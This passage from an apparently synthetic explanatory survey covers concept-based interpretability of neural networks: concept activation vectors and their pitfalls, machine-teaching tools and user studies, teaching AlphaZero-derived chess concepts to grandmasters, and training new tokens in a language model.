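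Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative examples are the cause. Both vectors point from lesions without visible vessels to lesions with them, so both may partly mean "vessels are visible". A user who reads that irregular vessels raise the melanoma score might be seeing the effect of vessels of any kind.

A similarity of 0.11 is small, and both concepts involve vessels, so this does not prove that the vectors are wrong. But nothing in the TCAV scores would have alerted a user to a problem. They were fairly consistent across layers, high for irregular features, as a dermatologist would expect, and similar with either set of negatives. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could give meaningful scores. A relative vector, with regular vessels as the negatives for irregular ones, would cancel what the two concepts have in common.

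The vectors for the confounders were more accurate, at 80–90%. In early layers, the spatial norms for "dark corners" were correctly high in the corners, but those for "dark borders" were high only at the top. After the researchers flipped the examples at random, accuracy improved and more layers gave significant TCAV scores, though the norms remained lopsided.

Even then, there was only weak evidence that dark corners affected the melanoma score. Rulers appeared to raise the score in one layer and lower it in a later one. The vectors in the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust one layer over the other.

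Like negative examples, altered probe examples can distort the result, as Brown and Kvinge (2022) showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*.

### Separating entangled vectors after training

If better examples are not available, a designer can adjust the vectors themselves. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, start from PatternCAVs, the differences between average activations described earlier, and fit all the vectors together while minimising

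$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\,\lVert CC^{\top}-I\rVert^2 .$$

The first term keeps each vector close to its own concept. The rows of $C$ are the vectors, scaled to length 1, so $CC^{\top}$ contains their cosine similarities. The second term grows as $CC^{\top}$ moves away from the identity matrix $I$, in which each vector has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with the others. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much separation counts. The network does not change.

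The invented stripes and dots from earlier show the trade. Their average activations were $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, with random photographs at $(0,0)$. Turning the two vectors apart equally until they are at right angles gives the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$:

| Average score along the "striped" vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Striped photographs | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| Dotted photographs | 2.53 | 1.41 |
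| Random photographs | 0 | 0 |

The vector is now better at separating stripes from dots but slightly worse at separating stripes from random photographs. Dotted photographs still score well above zero because only the vectors have changed, not the activations.

Erogullari and colleagues tested the method on photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes. "Necktie" and "moustache" were entangled because both are common in pictures of men. After fitting, the vectors were almost exactly at right angles, and their average AUC for recognising the concepts had fallen only slightly. AUC rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". Moderate values of $\alpha$ raised the average AUC a little, but very large ones lowered it sharply.

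They also used the vectors to edit faces with an image-generating network. A step along the original "necktie" vector added a moustache and glasses as well as a tie. A step along the separated vector added the tie with much less change to the rest of the face.

In another test, they stamped a date on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, then trained a network to recognise blond hair. White boxes often appeared alongside the dates. Removing the original "timestamp" direction from the activations made the network slightly more accurate on stamped pictures but much less accurate on clean ones. Removing the separated direction left it accurate on both.

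The method can only separate concepts that the designer has labelled examples of, so it does not address entanglement with unlabelled concepts. It also penalises every relationship between vectors, even when the concepts are related by meaning. For example, the vectors for "no beard" and "goatee", two of the 40 attributes, ought to point in opposite directions. Erogullari and colleagues allow different weights for chosen pairs, so a designer can concentrate on accidental associations and relax the penalty for pairs related by meaning.

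### Extreme activations in transformers

Transformers, the networks used in current language models and many image models, split an input into tokens (pieces of text or patches of a picture). Each token has its own activation, and its score for a concept is the dot product of that activation with the concept vector. Even a good concept vector can give a wrong answer if the designer combines the tokens' scores badly.

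In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of tokens inside a labelled concept with those of tokens from inputs without it. In one collection of photographs, only about 40% of the tokens inside a concept scored higher than 98% of the tokens from photographs without it, even in the best layers. The rest were hard to tell from background. Yet most photographs with the concept had at least one token that stood out. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, heat maps for "animal" and "person" both highlighted the dog, but only "animal" had tokens with extremely high scores.

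Goldberg and colleagues explain this by the way transformers mix information between tokens. In their simplified model, a part of the network that responds to the concept updates each score $s_i$ to

$$s_i+\lambda\sum_j \alpha_{ij}s_j ,\qquad \alpha_{ij}\propto e^{\gamma s_i s_j},$$

where the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1 for each token. A token with a high score therefore draws mostly on other tokens with high scores. Take ten tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and eight zeros, and let $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$. After one update the scores are 2.97, 1.57 and 0.30. The gap between the top two has grown by 39%, and the gap below them by 27%. After many updates the relative differences would disappear again, but Goldberg and colleagues argue that real networks have too few layers to get that far. Their theory does not explain why some tokens have higher scores to begin with.

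The practical rule is to report a concept as present if its highest-scoring token passes a strict threshold. The researchers compared this rule with the average over all tokens, with a summary token for the whole input, and with simply asking the model. The figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of reported concepts that are present with the share of present concepts that are reported, for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct:

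| Data | Average token | Summary token | Asking the model | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (photographs) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces (photographs) | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Detection was usually best when only the top 5–10% of the tokens inside a concept passed the threshold. A strict threshold helps because any patch in a picture can cause a false alarm. If a picture has 250 patches and 2% of background patches pass, about five will pass by chance, and nearly every picture will appear to contain the concept. To keep false alarms to 5% of pictures, only about one background patch in 5,000 can pass, assuming that the patches vary independently.

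The best threshold differs between concepts, so the designer needs labelled inputs to set it. A fixed threshold that let through the top 10% still beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets. The exact threshold made little difference for the features of sparse autoencoders, perhaps because their training already pushes most values to zero.

### A checklist before showing a concept to a user

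1. Look at the classifier's false positives. If they share a background or an object, add examples of it to the negatives and fit again.
2. Recompute the vector with different negatives: random examples, examples that lack the concept, and examples of its opposite. If its similarities to other concepts change in ways you can't explain, don't use the label.
3. Compare the table of similarities with the expectations you wrote down beforehand. Separate accidental pairs if necessary, and check each concept's AUC afterwards.
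4. Compute the TCAV score in several layers, and tell the user if they disagree about its direction.
5. In a convolutional network, plot the spatial norms of single vectors as well as their average.
6. In a transformer, set the threshold on the highest-scoring token, using labelled inputs that played no part in computing the vector.
7. Add or remove the concept in a few inputs and see whether the output changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using classifiers on activations only to generate hypotheses, which such interventions can then test.

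## Adding a concept by teaching it as a feature

A concept activation vector can only pick out a concept that the network already encodes. A user can instead build a small classifier for the concept, separate from the network, and use its output as a new term in the explanation. This takes knowledge of the subject but not of learning algorithms. Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Teaching*, describe how to do it. (Other researchers use the same name for choosing the best examples for a given learner, which is a different problem.)

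### What a teacher supplies

Simard and colleagues define a concept as a mapping from any example to a label. The concept "recipe", for instance, maps a web page to 1 if it contains a cooking recipe and to 0 otherwise. A feature is a concept that gives each example a number, such as how often the word "recipe" occurs. A teacher is a person who transfers a concept to the learning machine by choosing examples, labelling them, supplying features and stating how concepts relate, such as that tennis is a sport.

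A feature is itself a concept, so the teacher can teach it with its own examples, labels and features. Simard and colleagues call this process decomposition and compare it to how programmers split a program into functions.

Simard and colleagues argue that a teacher can supply features that can't be identified from the training data alone. Suppose a teacher has labelled ten pages, five of them recipes. A word that appears at random in half of all pages has a 1 in 512 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so among 10,000 such words, about 20 will do so by chance. A program that selects features from those ten pages can't distinguish these words from "recipe", but a person can. In their own example, a teacher chooses "recipe" over "the" even though "the" may give better results on the training set.

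They go further and call such features "immune to over-training", because the teacher chooses them independently of the training set. The choice is independent only if the teacher thinks of the feature before looking at the labelled pages. In their procedure, the teacher adds many features in response to errors on those pages.

### The teaching loop

The teacher needs a large and varied collection of unlabelled pages. For the recipe classifier, the loop runs roughly like this:

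1. Find some recipes by keyword search and some other pages at random. Label them, and start with one or two simple features.
2. Look for a page that the classifier gets wrong, and add it to the training set with the right label.
3. Retrain. If the classifier now gets every training page right, go back to step 2.
4. If it still gets a training page wrong, check the label, and correct it if necessary.
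5. If the label is right, the classifier lacks a feature. Add a list of words, or teach the missing concept as a small classifier of its own and use its output as a feature.
6. Retrain and continue until the classifier is good enough.

In step 2, the teacher should search deliberately, because rare kinds of recipe seldom come up at random. For example, a search for "source of proteins" may turn up recipes for insects.

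Here is step 5 with invented numbers. The classifier has one feature, $\ln(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of ingredient words on the page. A recipe and a restaurant menu each contain seven, so the feature equals 2.08 for both. Any formula that uses only this feature gives both pages the same output, so labelling more pages won't help the classifier distinguish them. Simard and colleagues call this problem feature blindness.

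Comparing the two pages, the teacher notices that only the recipe tells the reader what to do. She labels some pages with cooking instructions and some without, and supplies lists of kitchen verbs ("simmer", "whisk") and measures ("tablespoon"). The resulting small classifier returns 0.9 for the recipe and 0.1 for the menu. After retraining, the logit of the recipe classifier might be

$$s=-6+1\times\text{ingredients}+6\times\text{instructions},$$

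which is 1.48 for the recipe (a probability of 81%) and −3.32 for the menu (3%).

Sometimes the existing features contain the necessary information, but the model's formula can't combine them. For example, logistic regression can't learn to answer yes when exactly one of two features $A$ and $B$ is present and no otherwise. If the teacher adds a third feature, $AB$, which is 1 when both are present, the model can use the score $A+B-2AB-0.5$, which is positive only when the answer should be yes.

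Decomposition also helps when teachers change their minds. A teacher building a classifier for gardening pages may at first include botanical gardens and later exclude them. If "botanical garden" is its own concept, the teacher only has to change its relation to "gardening" rather than relabel every page.

Meek (2016), in *Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels*, calls the practice of adding features only when needed "error-driven featuring". This keeps the model small, but it depends on finding the errors. For example, a recipe classifier can fit all its training pages and still fail on a kind of recipe the teacher never thought to search for. Simard and colleagues leave open how to find such errors efficiently and how to decide when the classifier is good enough.

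### ICE and PICL

*ICE* (Simard, Chickering and colleagues, 2014) describes a platform that some of the same researchers had already built for this kind of work. They designed it for rare concepts. If one web page in 10,000 is a book review and a classifier needs 1,000 reviews to learn from, someone labelling random pages would have to go through ten million. The platform lets the teacher search for examples, retrains within seconds, and uses the new scores to suggest pages worth labelling. It could scan the scores of 35 million pages in under a quarter of a second. Teachers can add dictionaries (lists of related words, such as the months) or use someone else's classifier as a feature.

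Members of the ICE team tested it on three categories from the Open Directory Project, a catalogue of websites. The cooking classifier, for example, had dictionaries of ingredients, utensils and measurements. For comparison, they trained classifiers on all 330,398 labelled pages in the training set, with 10,000 common words and phrases as features. The last two rows of the table give recall (the share of a category's pages that the classifier finds) when 80% of the pages it reports are correct.

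| | Cooking | Mathematics | Video games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of teaching | 6.9 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Pages labelled | 767 | 588 | 406 |
| Features taught | 68 | 66 | 32 |
| Recall with ICE | 90% | 31% | 43% |
| Recall with 330,398 labels | 93% | 50% | 82% |

The cooking result is impressive for 767 labels, but the other two classifiers missed more than half of their pages. When the researchers kept the teachers' labels but replaced their dictionaries with the 10,000 common words and phrases, the classifiers improved. The person who taught "video games" didn't know that a "clan" is a group of players, so the classifier missed pages about clans. Here the training data could have revealed a feature that the teacher lacked, the reverse of what the 2017 paper emphasises. Taught features still have an advantage in an explanation, because a person can read 68 named dictionaries but not 10,000 separate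 weights.

Microsoft also used ICE for its voice assistant, Cortana. A domain expert with no training in machine learning took 135 minutes to build a classifier that detects compliments such as "Cortana, you are great". Williams, Lakshmiratan and Suarez (2015), apparently describing the same project, report excellent performance in the live service.

Microsoft's *Platform for Interactive Concept Learning (PICL)*, the successor to ICE, dates from 2015. Users can search, label, edit features, monitor accuracy and review errors, much as they could in ICE. In *Tech Showcase*, Pelton and Verwey present PICL as a toolkit for domain experts and list concept decomposition among its principles.

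### How untrained people break down a concept

Ng, Suh and Ramos note in *Understanding and Supporting Knowledge Decomposition for Machine Teaching* that machine teaching depends on people identifying and expressing useful knowledge, but little is known about how they do it. In *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?*, Ramos, Ng and colleagues (2020) had 20 people each spend 45 minutes teaching an imaginary system to label documents "business", "food" or both. Researchers played the system and said what it did not understand, and participants responded by breaking their concepts down further. For instance, they explained "header" using font size and the order of the content.

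Many participants assumed that a feature must belong to a single label, and some rejected "money" as too general to be useful. A teaching tool should explain that a linear classifier can make good use of such weak evidence by combining it with other features. The study didn't train a classifier, so it shows what knowledge people offer but not whether that knowledge improves one.

Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos (2019), in *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, observed six experienced teachers before testing novices with a working system. When the classifier wrongly accepted a page, the experienced teachers added a feature for the page's actual topic, such as "politics" for a White House press release mistaken for an article on films. Some then checked the new feature by looking at other documents containing its keywords.

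Next, 24 novices watched about 15 minutes of training videos, passed a quiz, and spent 45 minutes teaching a classifier to find travel articles in a collection of 90,000. Some also received prompts based on the experts' habits. The median F1 score was 0.24 with prompts and 0.22 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three experts who did the same task had a median of 0.29.

Wall and colleagues conclude that novices are not far behind experts, but all three groups produced poor classifiers. A classifier scores 0.24 if, for example, it finds 24% of the travel articles and only 24% of the articles it labels as travel are actually about travel. The researchers say they did not expect high quality after 45 minutes.

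Novices who made more features tended to get lower scores (correlation −0.47). Wall and colleagues think overfitting is the likely cause, which would contradict the claim that taught features are immune to it. People may also have added more features to try to fix classifiers that were doing badly.

Novices rarely discover such problems on their own. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) had 100 people recruited online teach an object recogniser with photographs they took at home or nearby. The participants sensibly varied the size, viewpoint, location and lighting, but they tested few unusual cases, and most kept the same strategy on a second attempt.

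Labels alone can also teach the wrong concept without lowering accuracy. In an example from Zhou (2022), in *Exploiting and Guiding User Interaction in Interactive Machine Teaching*, a classifier labelled a picture "cup" correctly and with about 70% confidence, but a heat map showed that it was relying on the face of the person holding the cup. Zhou built an interface called LookHere, in which users indicate the object by holding it or pointing at it while they teach. Twelve people with no background in AI tried it and three alternatives:

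| Interface | Time | Classification accuracy | Accuracy in locating the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 67 s | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| LookHere | 104 s | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Marking by clicks | 1,197 s | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Drawing outlines | 1,483 s | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Classification accuracy hardly differed between the interfaces, so a teacher who checked only accuracy would not have noticed that the classifiers taught with labels alone were mostly using the wrong parts of the input.

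### Defining a concept in words

Pinhanez (2019), in *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts*, argued that experts dislike labelling and should be able to teach a machine with concepts and definitions. Language models have since made this practical. A user can write "the page explains step by step how to prepare a dish" and have a model label thousands of pages.

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), a study for the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, compared this with older methods. In the study, 37 non-programmers built filters for YouTube comments they did not want to see. Each participant first labelled 100 comments on political topics, which became their personal test set. They then had up to 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order: one that learned from labelled examples, one that applied written rules,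 and one in which they wrote instructions for a language model.

Written instructions generally produced the best filters, and fastest. They caught more of the unwanted comments, while precision was about the same for all three methods. But performance often stopped improving within the first five minutes, because participants struggled to get the language model to follow finer distinctions. Many then pasted misclassified comments into their instructions as examples, or wrote instructions that resembled rules.

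Participants found labelling easiest when they recognised unwanted comments on sight but couldn't say what was wrong with them, rules easiest for particular topics or events, and instructions easiest for preferences that were both general and fairly clear. These findings are a useful guide to choosing a method for teaching a concept. "Cooking instructions" is general and fairly clear, so it suits an instruction, while a dermatologist's sense that a lesion looks suspicious is probably easier to teach by labelling examples.

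Given a written definition, a language model can do most of the labelling in the loop, but the user still has to inspect the errors. GPT-4.1's labels for the bird pictures in De Santis and colleagues' study often disagreed with human labels. The user should therefore label a random sample by hand, compare it with the language model's labels, and revise the definition where they disagree.

### When the model to be explained already exists

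In the teaching loop, a new feature becomes an input to the model under construction, and retraining lets the model use it. An inscrutable model already in use has no such input. Weld and Bansal proposed adding the taught feature to the explanatory model, but the inscrutable model may not represent the same concept.

The first test is whether the feature adds fidelity. Suppose a deep network detects recipes, and its explanation has only the term "ingredients". The teacher takes 200 new pages that all list ingredients and finds cooking instructions on half of them. The network returns 0.9 for 90 of the pages with instructions and 0.1 for the other 10. It returns 0.1 for 90 of the pages without instructions and 0.9 for the other 10.

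With "ingredients" alone, the best the explanatory model can do is return 0.5 for every page, which gives an average squared error of 0.16. If it also has the teacher's labels for "cooking instructions", it can return 0.82 for pages with instructions and 0.18 for the rest, which reduces the error by 64%, to 0.058.

For new pages, though, the explanation has to use the small classifier that the teacher built. If that classifier is wrong on a random fifth of the pages, the error falls only to 0.123, a reduction of 23%. A small gain can therefore mean that the feature is badly taught, even if the concept matches the network's behaviour well. Measuring fidelity with both the teacher's labels and the classifier's output distinguishes a badly taught feature from a concept that matches poorly.

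The second test is to train a concept activation vector on the teacher's labels for a fresh random sample of pages that list ingredients. If the vector were trained on the small classifier's outputs instead, it might represent only words like "simmer", because those outputs depend on the classifier's word lists. Using pages from the teaching loop is also risky, because the teacher found many of them by searching, and the vector could pick up the search terms.

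Suppose the linear classifier behind the vector is tested on 100 held-out pages, half of which contain cooking instructions. If it is right on 88, that layer encodes something correlated with cooking instructions. If it is right on only about 54, even after the designer tries other layers and more examples, the gain in fidelity may come from something else the network uses, such as the length of the page. The term then helps a user predict which pages the network will accept, but the explanation should not present it as the network's reason. If the vector is accurate but fidelity does not improve, the network may encode the instructions without using them, or the existing terms may already account for their effect.

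When a language model supplies the training labels, a person should still label the held-out pages. If a quarter of the held-out labels are wrong at random, a classifier that is 90% accurate will appear to be only 70% accurate. Consistent mistakes are harder to notice. If the language model also counts restaurant reviews that describe how a dish was cooked as examples of the concept, the vector will partly represent those reviews, and a test that uses the same model's labels will not detect the error.

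Passing both tests doesn't prove that the network uses the concept, but this is easy to check with text. The designer can delete the instructions from 50 recipes and, in a second copy of each, delete the same amount of other text. If the average output falls from 0.90 to 0.35 without the instructions but only to 0.86 without the other text, the network relies on the instructions or on particular words in them. Replacing the kitchen verbs with plainer ones while leaving the steps intact would help determine which.

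## Teaching people a concept they have no word for

A model may rely on a pattern that nobody has named, unlike "cooking instructions", which the teacher already understood before building a classifier for it. Some of the groups of image patches that ACE extracts may be examples. Labelling such a pattern with the nearest familiar word can mislead the user, so the designer may have to teach them a new term.

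### The smallest set of examples that teaches a concept

Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, asked which training examples a teacher should give a learner when the teacher already knows what the learner should conclude. The term "machine teaching" also refers to this problem. The teacher can be a program and the learner a person, so a designer could use this approach to teach a user a model's concept.

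Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, illustrate it with a rule that has a single threshold. Each item has a value between 0 and 1, and items at or above the threshold are positive. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and the learner has to find it to within 0.01:

- With random examples, the learner needs about 100. That many values lie about 0.01 apart on average, and the threshold could be anywhere between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one.
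- A learner who chooses which items to ask about needs about 7. Each time, the learner asks for the label of the middle item and discards the half that can't contain the threshold. After 7 questions the remaining range is 1/128, or 0.008.
- A teacher who knows the threshold needs only 2 examples, a negative one at 0.295 and a positive one at 0.305. Any threshold that fits both is within 0.005 of the right one.

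The teacher's advantage grows with the precision required. For an error of 0.0001, *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (Cao and Tsang, 2021) gives 10,000 examples for a learner that receives them at random, 13 for one that chooses which examples to have labelled, and 2 for one with a teacher.

In general, the teacher looks for a set of examples $D$ that minimises

$$\lVert\hat\theta(D)-\theta^*\rVert^2+\eta\,|D| ,$$

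where $\theta^*$ is the rule to teach, $\hat\theta(D)$ is the rule that the learner infers from the examples, $|D|$ is the number of examples, and $\eta$ sets the cost of each one. To calculate $\hat\theta(D)$, the teacher has to know how the learner learns.

Zhu and colleagues show that the right teaching example depends on how the learner learns. In their example, a learner has to find the slope $\theta$ in $y=\theta x$. Suppose the slope is 2 and the teacher shows the point $x=1$, $y=2$. A learner using ordinary least squares infers a slope of 2. A learner using ridge regression, which adds a penalty of $\lambda\theta^2$ for steep slopes, infers $xy/(x^2+\lambda)$, which equals 1 when $\lambda=1$. To teach this second learner a slope of 2 at $x=1$, the teacher has to show $y=4$, even though that point isn't on the line $y=2x$.

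Nobody knows the corresponding formula for a person. Zhu and colleagues say that a computer tutor must assume a model of how students learn, and that people may also be sensitive to the order of the examples. The two-example lesson could easily fail with a person. If the values are the sizes of skin lesions in photographs, a user may not see the difference between 0.295 and 0.305. If the two photographs also differ in colour, the user may conclude that colour is what matters. A designer therefore needs more than two examples, with larger differences between them and with other properties varied.

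The teacher can also learn about the student by testing, for example by asking for a prediction after every few examples. For learners that reveal nothing about their parameters, Cao and Tsang propose choosing a small set of examples that resembles the full data. Neither approach restores the guarantee that two examples are enough.

### Searching AlphaZero for unfamiliar chess concepts

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned only by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which rates moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked instead for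 concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They found candidate concepts as follows:

1. Go through AlphaZero's games and pick positions in which two versions of the program prefer different moves. The stronger version's rating was 75 points higher, which corresponds to scoring about 61% against the weaker one.
2. Run the search on each position. Keep the sequence of moves it selects and some sequences it considers worse, but skip pairs that it rates almost equally.
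3. Record the network's activation, at one layer, for every position in these sequences.
4. Find a vector along which the selected sequence scores higher than the worse ones after every move.

If $z_t^+$ is the activation after move $t$ of the selected sequence and $z_t^-$ is the one for a worse sequence, the last step is to solve

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for every } t .$$

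Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, favours vectors with many zeros. Some plans are good because they avoid something, and the inequality is reversed for those plans.

A vector of zeros satisfies these conditions as written, so a working version has to require a minimum positive gap, such as 1. Suppose that $z_t^+-z_t^-$ is $(2,1)$ after one move and $(1,-0.5)$ after the next. The solution is $v=(1,0)$, which gives gaps of 2 and 1. The second number in the activation gets a weight of zero because it is higher under the good plan after one move and lower after the next.

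Schut and colleagues concentrated on two layers near the end of the network. They fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions in the activations for each set. In one layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857. In the other, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers take the higher counts for AlphaZero's games as a sign that these layers may contain concepts that don't occur in human play.

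### Filtering the candidates

Many of the vectors stood for known ideas or applied to only one position. To find those that could be taught, Schut and colleagues first tried teaching them to another network. For each vector, they collected positions in which AlphaZero's plan scored higher along the vector than a worse plan. They then took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

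After 50 passes through a small set of concept positions, the early version played the test positions at a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. It improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

Schut and colleagues next filtered for novelty. They tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in the activations for AlphaZero's games, and again from those for human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

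A vector can pass the novelty filter even if some grandmasters know the idea, because the filter only compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them. Players may understand a plan but rarely get the chance to use it, or avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first attempted the puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

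| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| **All** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** | **+22** |

(The paper prints +6 for the last grandmaster, but 6 of 16 is 37.5% and 7 of 15 is 46.7%.)

Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because if 13 changes in whole puzzles add up to 11, with eight gains and two losses, their standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, though the changes aren't fully independent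 because each player accounts for several concepts.

What the grandmasters learned is much less certain. They may have understood the particular concepts, or only become more willing to consider the slow, odd-looking moves AlphaZero often plays. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility but think it is less likely for players of this strength, who routinely look for such moves, than for weaker players. They also mention differences in puzzle difficulty and call the study a proof of concept.

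To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers could have had a control group of grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to random positions and then take the same final test. They made this comparison for the student network but not for people. The network's results are a reason to make it with people too. Training on concept positions also improved the network's play on random positions, so at least part of what it learned was not specific to the concept.

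### What the grandmasters saw

One of the puzzles came from an opening in which the grandmaster chose the natural move, putting a bishop on a good central square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes Black to push a pawn, and then retreats to that same square. A few moves later White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. By the usual count this trades 9 points for 6, but it works because the pawn move has exposed Black's king, and without that move White would be losing.

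In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called part of this plan "not natural". The same grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four new ones afterwards.

Schut and colleagues suggest that the two plans both exploit an opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of White's pieces, but they admit that the shared idea isn't obvious. They also linked the vector to known concepts and found, for example, that the plan tends to increase White's space. They point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing ideas, so a new concept may need a new word.

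### Adding a new word to a language model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, created such words for a language model. A language model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token it reads. The researchers added a token with its own embedding to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and trained it like this:

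1. Start the new embedding from that of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single".
2. Take 700 questions, use each three times, and add a request for the new kind of answer, such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" stands for the new token.
3. For every question, collect an answer that shows the concept, written by a stronger model, and an answer that Gemma would normally give.
4. Adjust the new embedding so that the answers with the concept become more likely, both compared with the normal answers and compared with their own probability before training. Leave every other number in the model as it was.

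Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent. The word lets a user ask for a concept, but it doesn't correct the model's default behavior.

Hewitt and colleagues measured how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers each word closed. For example, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers averaged 1.2. With the word for "single sentence", Gemma's answers averaged about two sentences, which closed 98% of the gap.

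| Concept | New word | Description of the word | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **39%** |

The method also worked for five narrower topics, such as islands and payments. For four of them, the new word did about as well as a written description of the topic.

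People already have words for nearly all of these concepts. One test used new words for three concepts: short answers, answers with many numbers, and answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. The third is an exception because English has no word for it. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the new word for this concept and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt.

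Much of that success may have come from brevity, because 63% of the answers were also short. Hewitt and colleagues reply that only 4% were short when they asked for answers that were both numerical and more probable. But only 24% of the answers to that combined request were more probable, compared with 10% when they asked only for numerical answers. The word therefore seems to convey a little more than "short".

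Stronger models may not need trained words for simpler concepts. With ten examples in the prompt, Gemini-2.5-Pro followed the concepts in the table quite well, but Gemma did much worse than it had with the new words.

### Asking the model what the word means

After training a word, Hewitt and colleagues prompted Gemma to explain it, and they call the explanation a self-verbalization. For the word that produced wrong answers, the explanation included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although the training data contained no description of the word.

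A model can easily make up such a description, so the researchers tested each one by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. A description passes if it changes the answers in the same way the new word does. The table's third column gives the results for longer descriptions, which Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote after reading Gemma's answers to 12 questions about each word. The last column is for single words that Gemma offered as synonyms.

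Some synonyms worked although no person would have chosen them. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. A user who read "lack" in an explanation would probably not think of brevity.

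Other synonyms may reflect where training started more than the concept itself. The word for short text started from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone". Training the same word from several starting points would show which synonyms persist.

A bad description can also score highly. The description for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself did. It was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, or to leave sentences unfinished. Such replies are wrong, but a user who read the description would expect gibberish rather than plausible answers with factual errors. Gemini may also have drawn on the style of Gemma's answers rather than their content, as Hewitt and colleagues suspect happened with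 "like".

These tests measure how a description affects a language model, so a designer who wants to use the description in an explanation still has to test it on people. The designer can show participants the description and then 20 new answers, each produced with or without the new word at random, and ask them to guess which answers were produced with it. Someone who guesses blindly gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A second group should see a few example answers instead of the description, because examples alone may teach the concept just as well.

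## Removing a concept from an explanation, and from what the model represents

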